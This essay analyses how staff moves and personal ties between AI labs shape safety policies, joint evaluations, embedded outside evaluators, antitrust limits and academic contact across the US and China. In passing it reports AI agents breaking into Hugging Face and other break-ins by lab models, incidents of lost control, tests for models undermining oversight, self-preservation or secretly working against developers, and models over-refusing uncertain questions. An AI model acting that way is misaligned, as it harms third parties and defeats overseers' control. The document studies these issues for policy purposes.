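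California's law makes it harder for a large lab to operate without a framework, but it lets the lab decide most of what the framework says. In February 2026, the month after the law took effect, Anthropic rewrote its policy. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A lab that is only slightly ahead also takes fewer precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

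OpenAI had already added a similar exception when it revised its framework in April 2025. The exception allowed it to relax its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Labs can therefore copy each other's exceptions as well as their precautions, though competition could have led both companies to the same idea independently.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then said it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Scandinaro may have influenced the new version, but the accident gave the company a reason to change its rules no matter who was in charge. Similarly, the nuclear industry created INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident.

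### When cautious staff gather in one lab

If the most cautious researchers at several labs all move to the same one, its practices may improve while those of the labs they leave get worse. Suppose two labs have 40 safety specialists between them. A lab with no specialists has a 20 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and every ten it employs halve that chance. If each lab employs 20, each has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident. If all 40 move to one lab, its chance falls to about 1 percent, but the other lab's rises to 20 percent.

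| How the specialists are divided | Chance of an accident at lab A | Chance at lab B | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at each lab | 5% | 5% | 9.8% |
| 10 at A and 30 at B | 10% | 2.5% | 12.3% |
| None at A and 40 at B | 20% | 1.25% | 21% |
| 10 at A and 30 at B, but A keeps using the leavers' methods | 5% | 2.5% | 7.4% |

The total number of specialists never changes, but the overall risk more than doubles when they gather at B. The last row shows how movement could instead reduce the overall risk. If the ten who leave A have taught their methods to colleagues who still use them, B becomes safer and A stays as safe as before. INPO's loans are meant to achieve this.

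The example assumes that an accident at either lab would be equally serious and that each additional specialist helps less than the one before. Neither assumption is certain. If B is far ahead and only its models can cause a disaster, putting all 40 specialists there gives the best result. Some safety research may also need a large team, in which case two groups of 20 would achieve less than one group of 40.

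The loss to the old lab also depends on how much influence the people who left had. If OpenAI's managers were already ignoring Leike's team, as his criticism suggests, its departure might have made little difference to what the company released. But people who lose most arguments may still win a few important ones, and after they leave, perhaps nobody else will raise their objections.

The public record partly fits this pattern. Chang (2026) notes in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI staff had already moved to Anthropic before the July 2026 departures. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team, but it also published its first framework three years after Anthropic's founders left, and it later offered a large salary to attract a new head of preparedness. A lab that loses safety staff may try harder to replace them, especially if the departures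 make news.

Anthropic's record is harder to fit to the theory. It withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, even though by then it employed Leike and Vallone as well as its safety-minded founders. Its day-to-day testing may still have improved, because a researcher can design a better test without having a say in whether the company delays a release. People who change labs seem more likely to bring methods they control than commitments that only a company's leaders can keep.

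To show that the sorting of staff has this effect, researchers would need data on both careers and lab practices. Career profiles could show how many safety specialists each lab employs and where they worked before, though vague job titles would hide some of them. The data on practices would need to include how many days each lab tests a model before release, which dangers it looks for, whether outsiders can examine the model and how often test results delay a launch. Labs already publish some of this in the reports that accompany new models, but not in a consistent form.

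Researchers could then compare changes at the two labs after each move with changes at similar labs that nobody had left or joined. Interviews could establish whether a new test came from the newcomer, a published paper or an outside evaluator. Departures for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a family's move to another city, would be the most useful to study, for the same reason that deaths were useful in the study of royal families. If a lab's testing shrank only after such departures, the loss of staff would be a likely cause. But people may have left because the lab had already become less careful if testing started to shrink before they went.

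## Have personal ties calmed disputes between AI labs?

Rival AI labs employ many people who once worked together, and those labs have both helped and sued each other. To judge whether old ties calmed a dispute, we need to know whether it eased, whether former colleagues took part, and what else could explain the result. Employees of rival labs have often acted together, but they seldom had the power to change what their companies did. The leaders who had that power also had old ties, but these did not stop them from fighting. They cooperated mainly when accidents and public pressure gave them a reason to.

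### Tests and research that labs shared

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which looked for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, and measured how well a model could undermine human oversight. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

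The results were mixed. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, but three other OpenAI models more often helped with drug synthesis or biological weapons. Anthropic's models were more cautious, though they sometimes confirmed a user's delusions and refused up to 70 percent of questions they were unsure about.

A lab that publishes a rival's faults may look hostile, which is allegedly why DeepMind blocked a paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem by inviting each other to test their models. Neither gave up much, since the models were already public and the tests exposed few secrets, and both companies could present themselves as open. Soon afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use. Both companies said this was unrelated to the tests.

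Jan Leike had been at Anthropic for about a year by then and could have helped arrange the exchange with his former colleagues at OpenAI. But Anthropic's report does not list him among its eight authors, and two safety teams with no shared history would have had the same reasons to try it.

In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or another model can check it for signs of bad intent. The paper warned that some training methods could make this reasoning unreadable, and urged developers to consider that when choosing how to train. No company promised anything, so the paper hardly counts as de-escalation. Its lead authors, Tomek Korbak of UK AISI and Mikita Balesni of the testing organisation Apollo Research, worked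 outside the competing labs, which may have made it easier for the labs' staff to join in. Both later moved to OpenAI, where their outside contacts became a problem.

### Employees who signed together

In 2024, current and former employees of two competing labs, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, jointly demanded that AI companies let them criticise their employers over risks without retaliation and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, TIME reported.

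In early 2026, OpenAI and Google employees publicly supported Anthropic, a competitor, in its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models. They did so at some risk to their standing at work. OpenAI still signed its own agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute, so its employees' goodwill did not decide which contracts it accepted.

The largest joint action was a statement of 28 July 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that they included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, almost a quarter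 of the total. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signers had passed 1,200.

Senior people signed the statement as well as junior staff. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, and the company endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's signers included its head of safety, Saachi Jain, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who was already at OpenAI before Amodei left. Days earlier, the companies had disagreed in public over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign a joint statement supporting them, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, and published its own position three days later. The labs' employees could therefore agree about one danger even while their companies disagreed about another.

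Former colleagues clearly took part, but that alone doesn't show that their ties mattered. People who fear the same thing may sign the same statement without having met. Matching the 867 names with career profiles could show whether researchers who had worked at two labs signed more often than colleagues in similar jobs who had worked at one. The selection effect could still explain a difference, since worried people may also change jobs more.

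The signers also did not ask their own employers to slow down alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many AI leaders thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but a lab that slowed by itself would lose ground to the others. Friends at a rival lab can't remove this problem if they have no say in that lab's plans.

### Leaving without joining a rival

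Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in the week before 12 September 2026. He criticised both companies in posts quoted in The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said they were racing towards AI systems that improve themselves and "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

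When Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and joined Anthropic, his criticism of OpenAI also served Anthropic's interests. Coxon's accusation gave neither lab an advantage over the other. Coxon knew both from the inside, so neither could easily dismiss him as a competitor's recruit. But he also gave up any say in what either lab did next and could influence them only through colleagues and the public.

Some colleagues answered Coxon openly. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he and others there did worry about AI killing everyone, and that he put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* says that Coxon's departure helped bring such fears into the mainstream. Amodei published his call for a slowdown only days later, but the reasons he gave were AI's growing ability to improve itself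 and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The resignation may have affected the timing, but an essay that long was probably already under way.

People can also put pressure on a lab by refusing to join it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. If he is right, a lab can copy a rival's precautions without hiring anyone from that rival. But his evidence is his own recollection, which flatters Anthropic, and the companies could have been responding to customers, journalists or new laws.

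### Altman matches Amodei's pledge

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators continuing access, companies and democratic governments would coordinate on standards and speed, and those governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could take alone. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) reported that the company promised evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to check its safety measures, report incidents and examine models during training.

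Altman replied the same day that this was a great idea and "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right". A company's public promise to match a fierce rival's precaution is a clear step towards restraint, provided the company keeps it.

All three men had been at OpenAI in its early years. But Demis Hassabis, who never worked there, also supported the essay, writing that "the direction is correct" although the details needed work. The respondent whose own agents had just broken into another company promised the most, and neither Hassabis nor Musk made a matching pledge.

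Altman had also been leaning towards a slowdown before Amodei proposed one. In late July he said he had discussed the need for a slowdown, and on 11 September he said OpenAI was considering one, preferably together with other companies. Pachocki had published a similar warning. So Altman may have welcomed the proposal because it fitted his plans, regardless of who made it.

Paul Christiano, another former colleague with some influence at that moment, had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and had just joined its nonprofit board and its safety committee. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, quotes him saying that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. METR grew out of his research centre, so he had contacts outside the company as well as a vote inside it. Altman made his promise a few days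 after Christiano's appointment, but there is no evidence that Christiano had anything to do with it.

### What the labs had delivered by December 2026

Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The same day, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, wrote in a public letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they examine. Accenture does not meet that condition because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

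The arrangement with METR came closer to the promise. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. METR can publish its findings on risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly object to the removals. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets.

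OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The terms, as reported in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and in the press, are narrower than Anthropic's terms for METR.

| Evaluator and lab | Length | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legal advice or model architecture |
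| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Nothing outside that run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
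| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessments may still find important faults, since Apollo will publish two reports and OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But thezvi notes that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and that none of them has the task of checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of an evaluator's team. By December, OpenAI had kept part of its promise and Anthropic had largely kept its own with one evaluator, though nobody can yet know whether that evaluator's access will be permanent.

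Outside pressure explains OpenAI's agreements at least as well as a wish to keep a promise to Amodei. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had sued the company shortly before, citing 80 incidents of lost control. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, which it had signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI. The accord is voluntary and includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's reply to Amodei.

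OpenAI acted on its proposal for a shared measure of progress. By late November it had published figures showing how its models' ability to predict text had changed over time. Competitors can compare these figures with their own, but they can't tell from one company's past figures how fast it is progressing now.

Personal ties made the evaluators' work harder in some ways. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni, two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who saw them may be less willing to help an evaluator who asks an awkward question.

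David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. To limit conflicts of interest, its team inside Anthropic works apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic also keeps its model architecture from the team, partly because evaluators may work for other companies. METR now works inside both leading labs and would be an obvious channel between them, but the rules that persuaded the labs to let it in also prevent it from passing much information from one to the other.

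### What rivals may agree to

Even leaders who trust each other may break the law if they agree to slow down. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A lab may decide alone to delay a model, and labs can usually share a safety test. A joint promise to train more slowly would be much riskier legally, and antitrust officials had not said whether they would allow one. Amodei acknowledged in September that his plan would need some exemptions.

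*Coordinated Pausing*, a policy paper, sets out several ways for labs to stop work when a model shows dangerous capabilities. Each lab could decide for itself under public pressure, or they could all sign an agreement to pause. They could also share one auditor and pause together if any lab's model failed its tests, or the law could require them to test and pause. An agreement between the labs carries the clearest antitrust risk, while a legal duty carries almost none because the labs wouldn't be promising each other anything.

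This may be why Amodei turned to legislation in November. His outline includes compulsory evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. In its policy plan, OpenAI promised to work with other frontier labs on shared standards "with or without government support", but that promise doesn't include an agreed limit on speed. Embedded evaluators could help with either approach. An evaluator inside both labs might notice a broken pause sooner than a newly hired employee could, though METR's present contracts don't give it that job.

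### Founders who keep fighting

In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The jury concluded that he knew, or should have known, about OpenAI's move towards profit years before he sued in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk called the decision a technicality and said he would appeal.

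Elon Musk has been readier to settle with Apple than with OpenAI, which he helped to found. One of his companies sued the two together, and by September 2026 it had settled with Apple. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that a judge refused to let OpenAI see the terms. A shared past evidently didn't make OpenAI the easier opponent to settle with, but OpenAI is also the closer competitor, and Apple may have offered something that OpenAI could not.

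The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have fought mostly in public statements. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads that mocked the introduction of advertising in chatbots, and Altman called them dishonest. After OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon, Amodei accused OpenAI of lying about the agreement in a memo that was leaked. He later apologised for the memo's tone.

Some lawyers fought harder against former colleagues to prove their loyalty to clients who could replace them. In these quarrels, Musk has nobody above him to convince, because he controls his companies. Amodei does have people to convince. Anthropic's staff, investors and customers chose it partly because it claims to be more careful than OpenAI, and a friendly relationship with Altman might make them doubt the difference.

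The timing also counts against loyalty as the main cause. Amodei disagreed with OpenAI's leaders before he left. Sutskever was still at OpenAI when he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" in a memo to the board, and the accusation became public in 2025 (Transformer's *A federal AI backstop is not as insane as it sounds*). Neither man had a new employer to be loyal to at the time. Musk sued six years after he left OpenAI's board and about a year after he founded a competitor. If he had long known about OpenAI's move towards profit, as the jury found, competition seems to explain the timing of his lawsuit better than loyalty or a new sense of betrayal.

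The pressure to prove loyalty applies better to employees. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had a manager who could punish them for seeming too close to outsiders, and their remaining colleagues have reason to show that they avoid outsiders.

Altman and Amodei's personal history can't by itself explain why Altman adopted Amodei's idea within hours in September, because they had the same history in February, when they were attacking each other's honesty. Between those dates, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees called for a way to slow down, and both companies admitted to further break-ins by their models. Knowing each other may have made a quick reply easier, but Altman could have read Amodei's essay online and answered it in public even if they had never met.

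## What do universities add, at home and between the United States and China?

Universities can influence conflict between AI labs by training people who later work for competitors, publishing research that any lab can use, and employing experts who can judge a lab without depending on it for a salary. This influence doesn't require leaders to be friends, and the founders of rival labs have often fought despite having had the same teachers or early employers. The growth of industry has damaged open research and independent judgement more than it has training. Universities may matter most between the United States and China, where researchers who move between the two countries' employers must usually also cross a border.

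### Teachers and colleagues in common

Ilya Sutskever did his doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, then worked at Google and co-founded OpenAI. Students who share a supervisor learn the same methods and often write papers together before they join different companies. These ties formed before the rivalry, like those between business owners in Surat's old city. But those owners still belonged to the same associations when the riot began, whereas students leave their research group when they graduate.

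Many people who now lead rival labs trained at the same company. *Pathways to AGI* traces several of them to Google Brain, Google's former research group. Dario Amodei joined it in October 2015 and left for OpenAI in July 2016. Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, was there from 2015 to 2018. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz also worked there before they went to OpenAI. The paper goes too far when it calls Google Brain the main training ground for the builders of every frontier model, because Google DeepMind began as a separate company in London.

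Google Brain did part of a university's job by publishing important research, including the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. But a company can stop publishing when doing so is no longer profitable, as DeepMind's later limits on publication suggest.

Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, compared 11,535 professors in all fields who moved between American universities from 2011 to 2020 with more than 200,000 who stayed. After a move, the share of a professor's co-authors who were new rose by about two percentage points. Some movers had already begun to find more new co-authors four years before they moved, so a wider network may have led to the move.

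Two extra newcomers among every hundred co-authors is a small change, so most professors probably kept working with much the same kinds of people as before. But none of these professors had joined a company, and a professor who goes to a frontier lab may no longer be able to tell old co-authors what the new work is about.

The number of papers the professors published stayed within about 5 percent of what their earlier record predicted. Moving to a more prestigious university didn't bring a lasting improvement either. If the same holds for people who leave for industry, a university loses about as much research as the company gains, and the public loses any of that research the company keeps secret.

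### Where new PhDs go

In 2010, new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada split almost evenly between companies and universities. Companies then hired a growing share until 2022. The numbers below are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses an annual survey of university departments. The percentages leave out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in other kinds of work.

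| Year of survey data | To industry | To universities | To government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 67% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Stanford HAI thinks the recent fall in industry's share of new PhDs challenges the belief that universities are losing their experts. The share fell because universities hired 66 more new PhDs in 2024 than in 2022, while companies hired only eight more.

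But the survey records only a graduate's first job. Someone who takes a university post in 2024 and joins a lab in 2026 still counts as an academic, and senior professors who leave aren't counted at all. Losing one professor who supervises ten students could matter more than gaining several new graduates. The numbers are also small enough for a few departments to change the result.

Even with a larger academic staff, universities may still be unable to study the most capable systems. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Companies produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024 and, according to Stanford HAI, more than 90 percent in 2025. Stanford HAI also reports that the most capable models are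 the least transparent. A summary by the United Nations University notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, the amount of data or the training time for some of their largest models.

### A place where rivals can work together

Universities are useful neutral ground because they don't sell a competing model and usually publish their results openly. Six labs would need 15 agreements to exchange staff in pairs, but only six to send staff to the same university. A safety method developed there would also reach every lab at once, so a trailing lab couldn't undercut the leader by being the only one to use it.

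*The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) proposes "reverse sabbaticals", in which people from industry spend time at a university and then return to their employer. It also suggests grants that require one leader from a university and one from industry, and doctoral students paid jointly by universities and company labs. The proposals are meant to improve science, but a reverse sabbatical also has the main advantages of a secondment. The visitor still works for the company, and could share an office with someone from a rival.

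However, a company would probably forbid the visitors to discuss its unreleased models, so the work would have to use public models or problems that every lab shares. Students partly funded by a lab may also avoid subjects that would embarrass it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports signs that industry has already influenced what safety researchers choose to investigate. A university whose AI department depends on one lab's money is no longer neutral between that lab and its competitors.

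### Zico Kolter's two jobs

Some professors keep their university post and take a second one at a lab. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. OpenAI (2024) said it wanted his expertise in AI safety. A month later he became chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Sam Altman left the committee. Until then the committee had only made recommendations, but Fortune (2024) reported that it could now delay a new model until OpenAI dealt with its concerns.

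Kolter's position became more formal when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit controls the company that builds and sells the models, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out how the two are connected. The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee can halt a release even if the model satisfies OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

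Unlike most people with ties to two organisations, then, Kolter has a formal say in what one of them does. He has apparently used it. In November 2025 he would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever had to act (Fortune, 2025), but the following spring he testified during Musk's lawsuit that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for information had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. Kolter also said nobody had resisted. As a director of the nonprofit that controls the company, he had a reason to present the arrangement favourably, and the public still doesn't know which models he meant or what was wrong with them.

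The July attack on Hugging Face raises doubts about how much the committee sees. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity by its agents with an evaluation on 27 June, but advised that there was no need to stop it. Nobody outside the company knows whether they told the committee. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. A right to attend board meetings helps little if managers don't realise that an issue is important enough to bring to the board.

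Even so, Kolter probably has better access than OpenAI's outside evaluators. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) describes the evaluators' terms as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. However, the evaluators can publish some of their findings, while Kolter has said little. He had not commented publicly on the break-ins by 11 September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

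His silence could be a director's ordinary duty of confidentiality, but it is also what critics of such appointments expect. When Paul Christiano joined the same board and committee, one commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* argued that people who attach themselves to AI companies are no longer willing to speak honestly about what those companies are doing. Hinton came to a similar view of his own position. He worked for Google for about ten years while holding his post at Toronto, then resigned in 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google.

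Kolter's university job, however, gives him some protection that an OpenAI manager lacks. If he voted against a profitable model and lost his seat, he would still have a career. Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a conference biography, also lists him as a co-founder of Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, and as an expert for the engineering company Bosch. AI labs are natural customers for Gray Swan, and if several of them buy from it, he has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI's rivals. This could count as a conflict of interest or as a cross-cutting tie.

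A joint post like Kolter's, as a professor and a member of OpenAI's board, seems worth having if it comes with the power to stop something at the lab. A professor who only advises a lab gives up the freedom to criticise it and gets little in return. But one person can't supply both access to a lab and independence from it, so his university also needs colleagues who have no connection with any lab and can make criticisms that he can't.

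There is no evidence that Kolter has calmed a dispute between labs. In their October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the dismissed safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI's oversight bodies, including Kolter's committee, to defend close work with outside experts. Kolter is a professor who belongs to two institutions himself, so he should understand the case for such work. He may also be wary of making that case, since he would be defending people whom the company accused of sharing too much.

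### Studying in one country and working in another

American universities train many of the people who could connect AI research in the United States with research elsewhere. Stanford HAI reports that 55 percent of the people who earned doctorates in AI software and related subjects in the United States in 2024, about 3,300 of 6,030, were not US residents. Its definition of AI is much wider than the one used in the survey of new PhDs. The figure doesn't show how many were Chinese. Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates to fall because the US government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign students from enrolling.

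A Chinese graduate who stays in the United States may keep in touch with teachers and classmates in China, and one who goes home may keep in touch with Americans. Visa limits reduce these ties, but they may not keep knowledge from Chinese labs. In a hypothetical example, 100 Chinese students earn American doctorates in a year, and 80 stay while 20 return. Stricter rules then cut the number of students to 60 and make it harder to stay, so 30 stay and 30 return. The number of people with friends in both countries falls from 100 to 60, but Chinese employers gain 30 American-trained researchers instead of 20.

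The effect would be different if the rules mostly kept students from coming at all. Fewer people would take American methods to China, but fewer would know anyone in an American lab. A government that sees AI as a race might accept this trade. But if it also wants to avoid a misunderstanding with China, it would be giving up people who could explain one side to the other.

A Chinese lab may not need many people with foreign training. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) says that DeepSeek, whose models compete with those of American labs, employs only domestic researchers, many of whom have never studied or worked at a university abroad. This claim needs caution because the paper is a history of weather forecasting that makes it in passing and gives no count of DeepSeek's staff. Some of the researchers may also have gone abroad. If the description is broadly right, few of DeepSeek's engineers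 have former classmates at OpenAI or Anthropic whom they could ask about a rumour.

Some experienced people have moved to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui, for example, took senior-level knowledge of a rival with him when he moved from DeepMind to ByteDance in 2025. His move alone doesn't show whether people leave mainly for money, family, better jobs or politics. The departure that *The First Compute Arms Race* explains best is Alán Aspuru-Guzik's move from Harvard to Canada in 2018, which he said was mainly because of the political climate in the United States. Hostility towards foreigners or universities may therefore drive away people whom visa rules were not meant to affect, and some of them will settle in countries friendly to the United States.

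Researchers in the United States and China can still read each other's published work without a visa. According to UNU, Chinese work made up 33 of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024. American researchers therefore miss more by losing contact with China than they did a few years ago. But reading a paper doesn't create a personal tie, and a government can't learn from it whether the people who wrote it are worried about the same dangers.

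### What scientists achieved at Pugwash

During the Cold War, scientists from hostile states met for this purpose. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and several other scientists called on researchers to assess the danger of nuclear weapons together. The first meeting took place two years later in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village that gave its name to the conferences that followed. The 22 scientists there included Americans, Soviets and a Chinese physicist, Zhou Peiyuan.

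The participants came as private individuals, so they could explore an idea without committing their governments, then take it home to people who made decisions. Jerome Wiesner, for example, attended the 1960 conference in Moscow shortly before he became President Kennedy's science adviser.

The United States wanted a ban on nuclear tests to include inspections inside the Soviet Union, because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a distant instrument, but Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested placing sealed automatic seismic recorders in each country. Khrushchev offered to accept a few that December. The two governments still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal.

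The scientists had turned an argument about trust into a technical question, and a head of government used their answer. But the treaty succeeded by avoiding the problem the recorders were meant to solve. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both leaders a strong reason to reach some agreement, whatever their scientists said.

Supporters of Pugwash have a better case on missile defence. In the 1960s, American participants argued that if one side built a system to shoot down missiles, the other would build more missiles. Soviet leaders found this strange at first, because defence seemed harmless. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, rejected the argument when President Johnson raised the subject in 1967. Five years later, the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. Soviet scientists who had heard the argument at Pugwash and elsewhere may have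 helped to change their leaders' minds. The leaders could also have changed their minds because missile defences were expensive and the United States had begun to build its own.

Pugwash and one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Sceptics have replied that the Soviet state decided which of its scientists could attend and used the meetings for propaganda, and that the number of nuclear weapons kept rising for decades. Governments are also more willing to let their scientists talk when they already want an agreement, so agreements that followed the meetings may not have resulted from them. Pugwash couldn't make leaders want agreements, but it probably made some easier to design and understand once they did.

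### Which of its conditions hold for AI?

| What helped Pugwash | For AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientists on both sides understood the same physics | Holds: researchers in both countries read and cite each other's papers |
| Participants didn't work for competing businesses | Mostly fails: companies build over 90 percent of notable models |
| Some participants could reach national leaders | Uncertain, and harder for academics than for heads of labs |
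| Governments let scientists travel and talk | Weaker: the United States has revoked student visas |
| They could propose a precise, checkable measure | Partly holds: researchers can test a finished model, but not training they can't see |

Like today's AI developers, the physicists at Pugwash had secrets, and some had designed weapons. But they worked mainly for governments and universities, so their employers did not stand to lose customers from an agreement to limit weapons. The leading AI companies compete for the same users, and American antitrust law would restrict what the American ones could promise each other at a similar conference. Professors who don't work for an AI lab could speak more freely but would know less about the newest systems.

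The problem also exists in weather forecasting. *The First Compute Arms Race* describes early computer forecasting as the work of a small group of researchers at universities and public agencies around the world, while a company, DeepMind, is now probably the leader in AI weather models. Governments that want scientific contact across borders increasingly need to involve people whose employers have commercial secrets.

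University researchers in both countries could begin by testing models that are already public. DeepSeek lets anyone download several of its models, and American and Chinese universities can run the same safety tests on them as on openly available American models. They could compare results without asking a company for its secrets, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's released models. But at least some of the researchers would probably have to meet to agree on what counts as a dangerous result.

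## What happens when people move between labs and governments?

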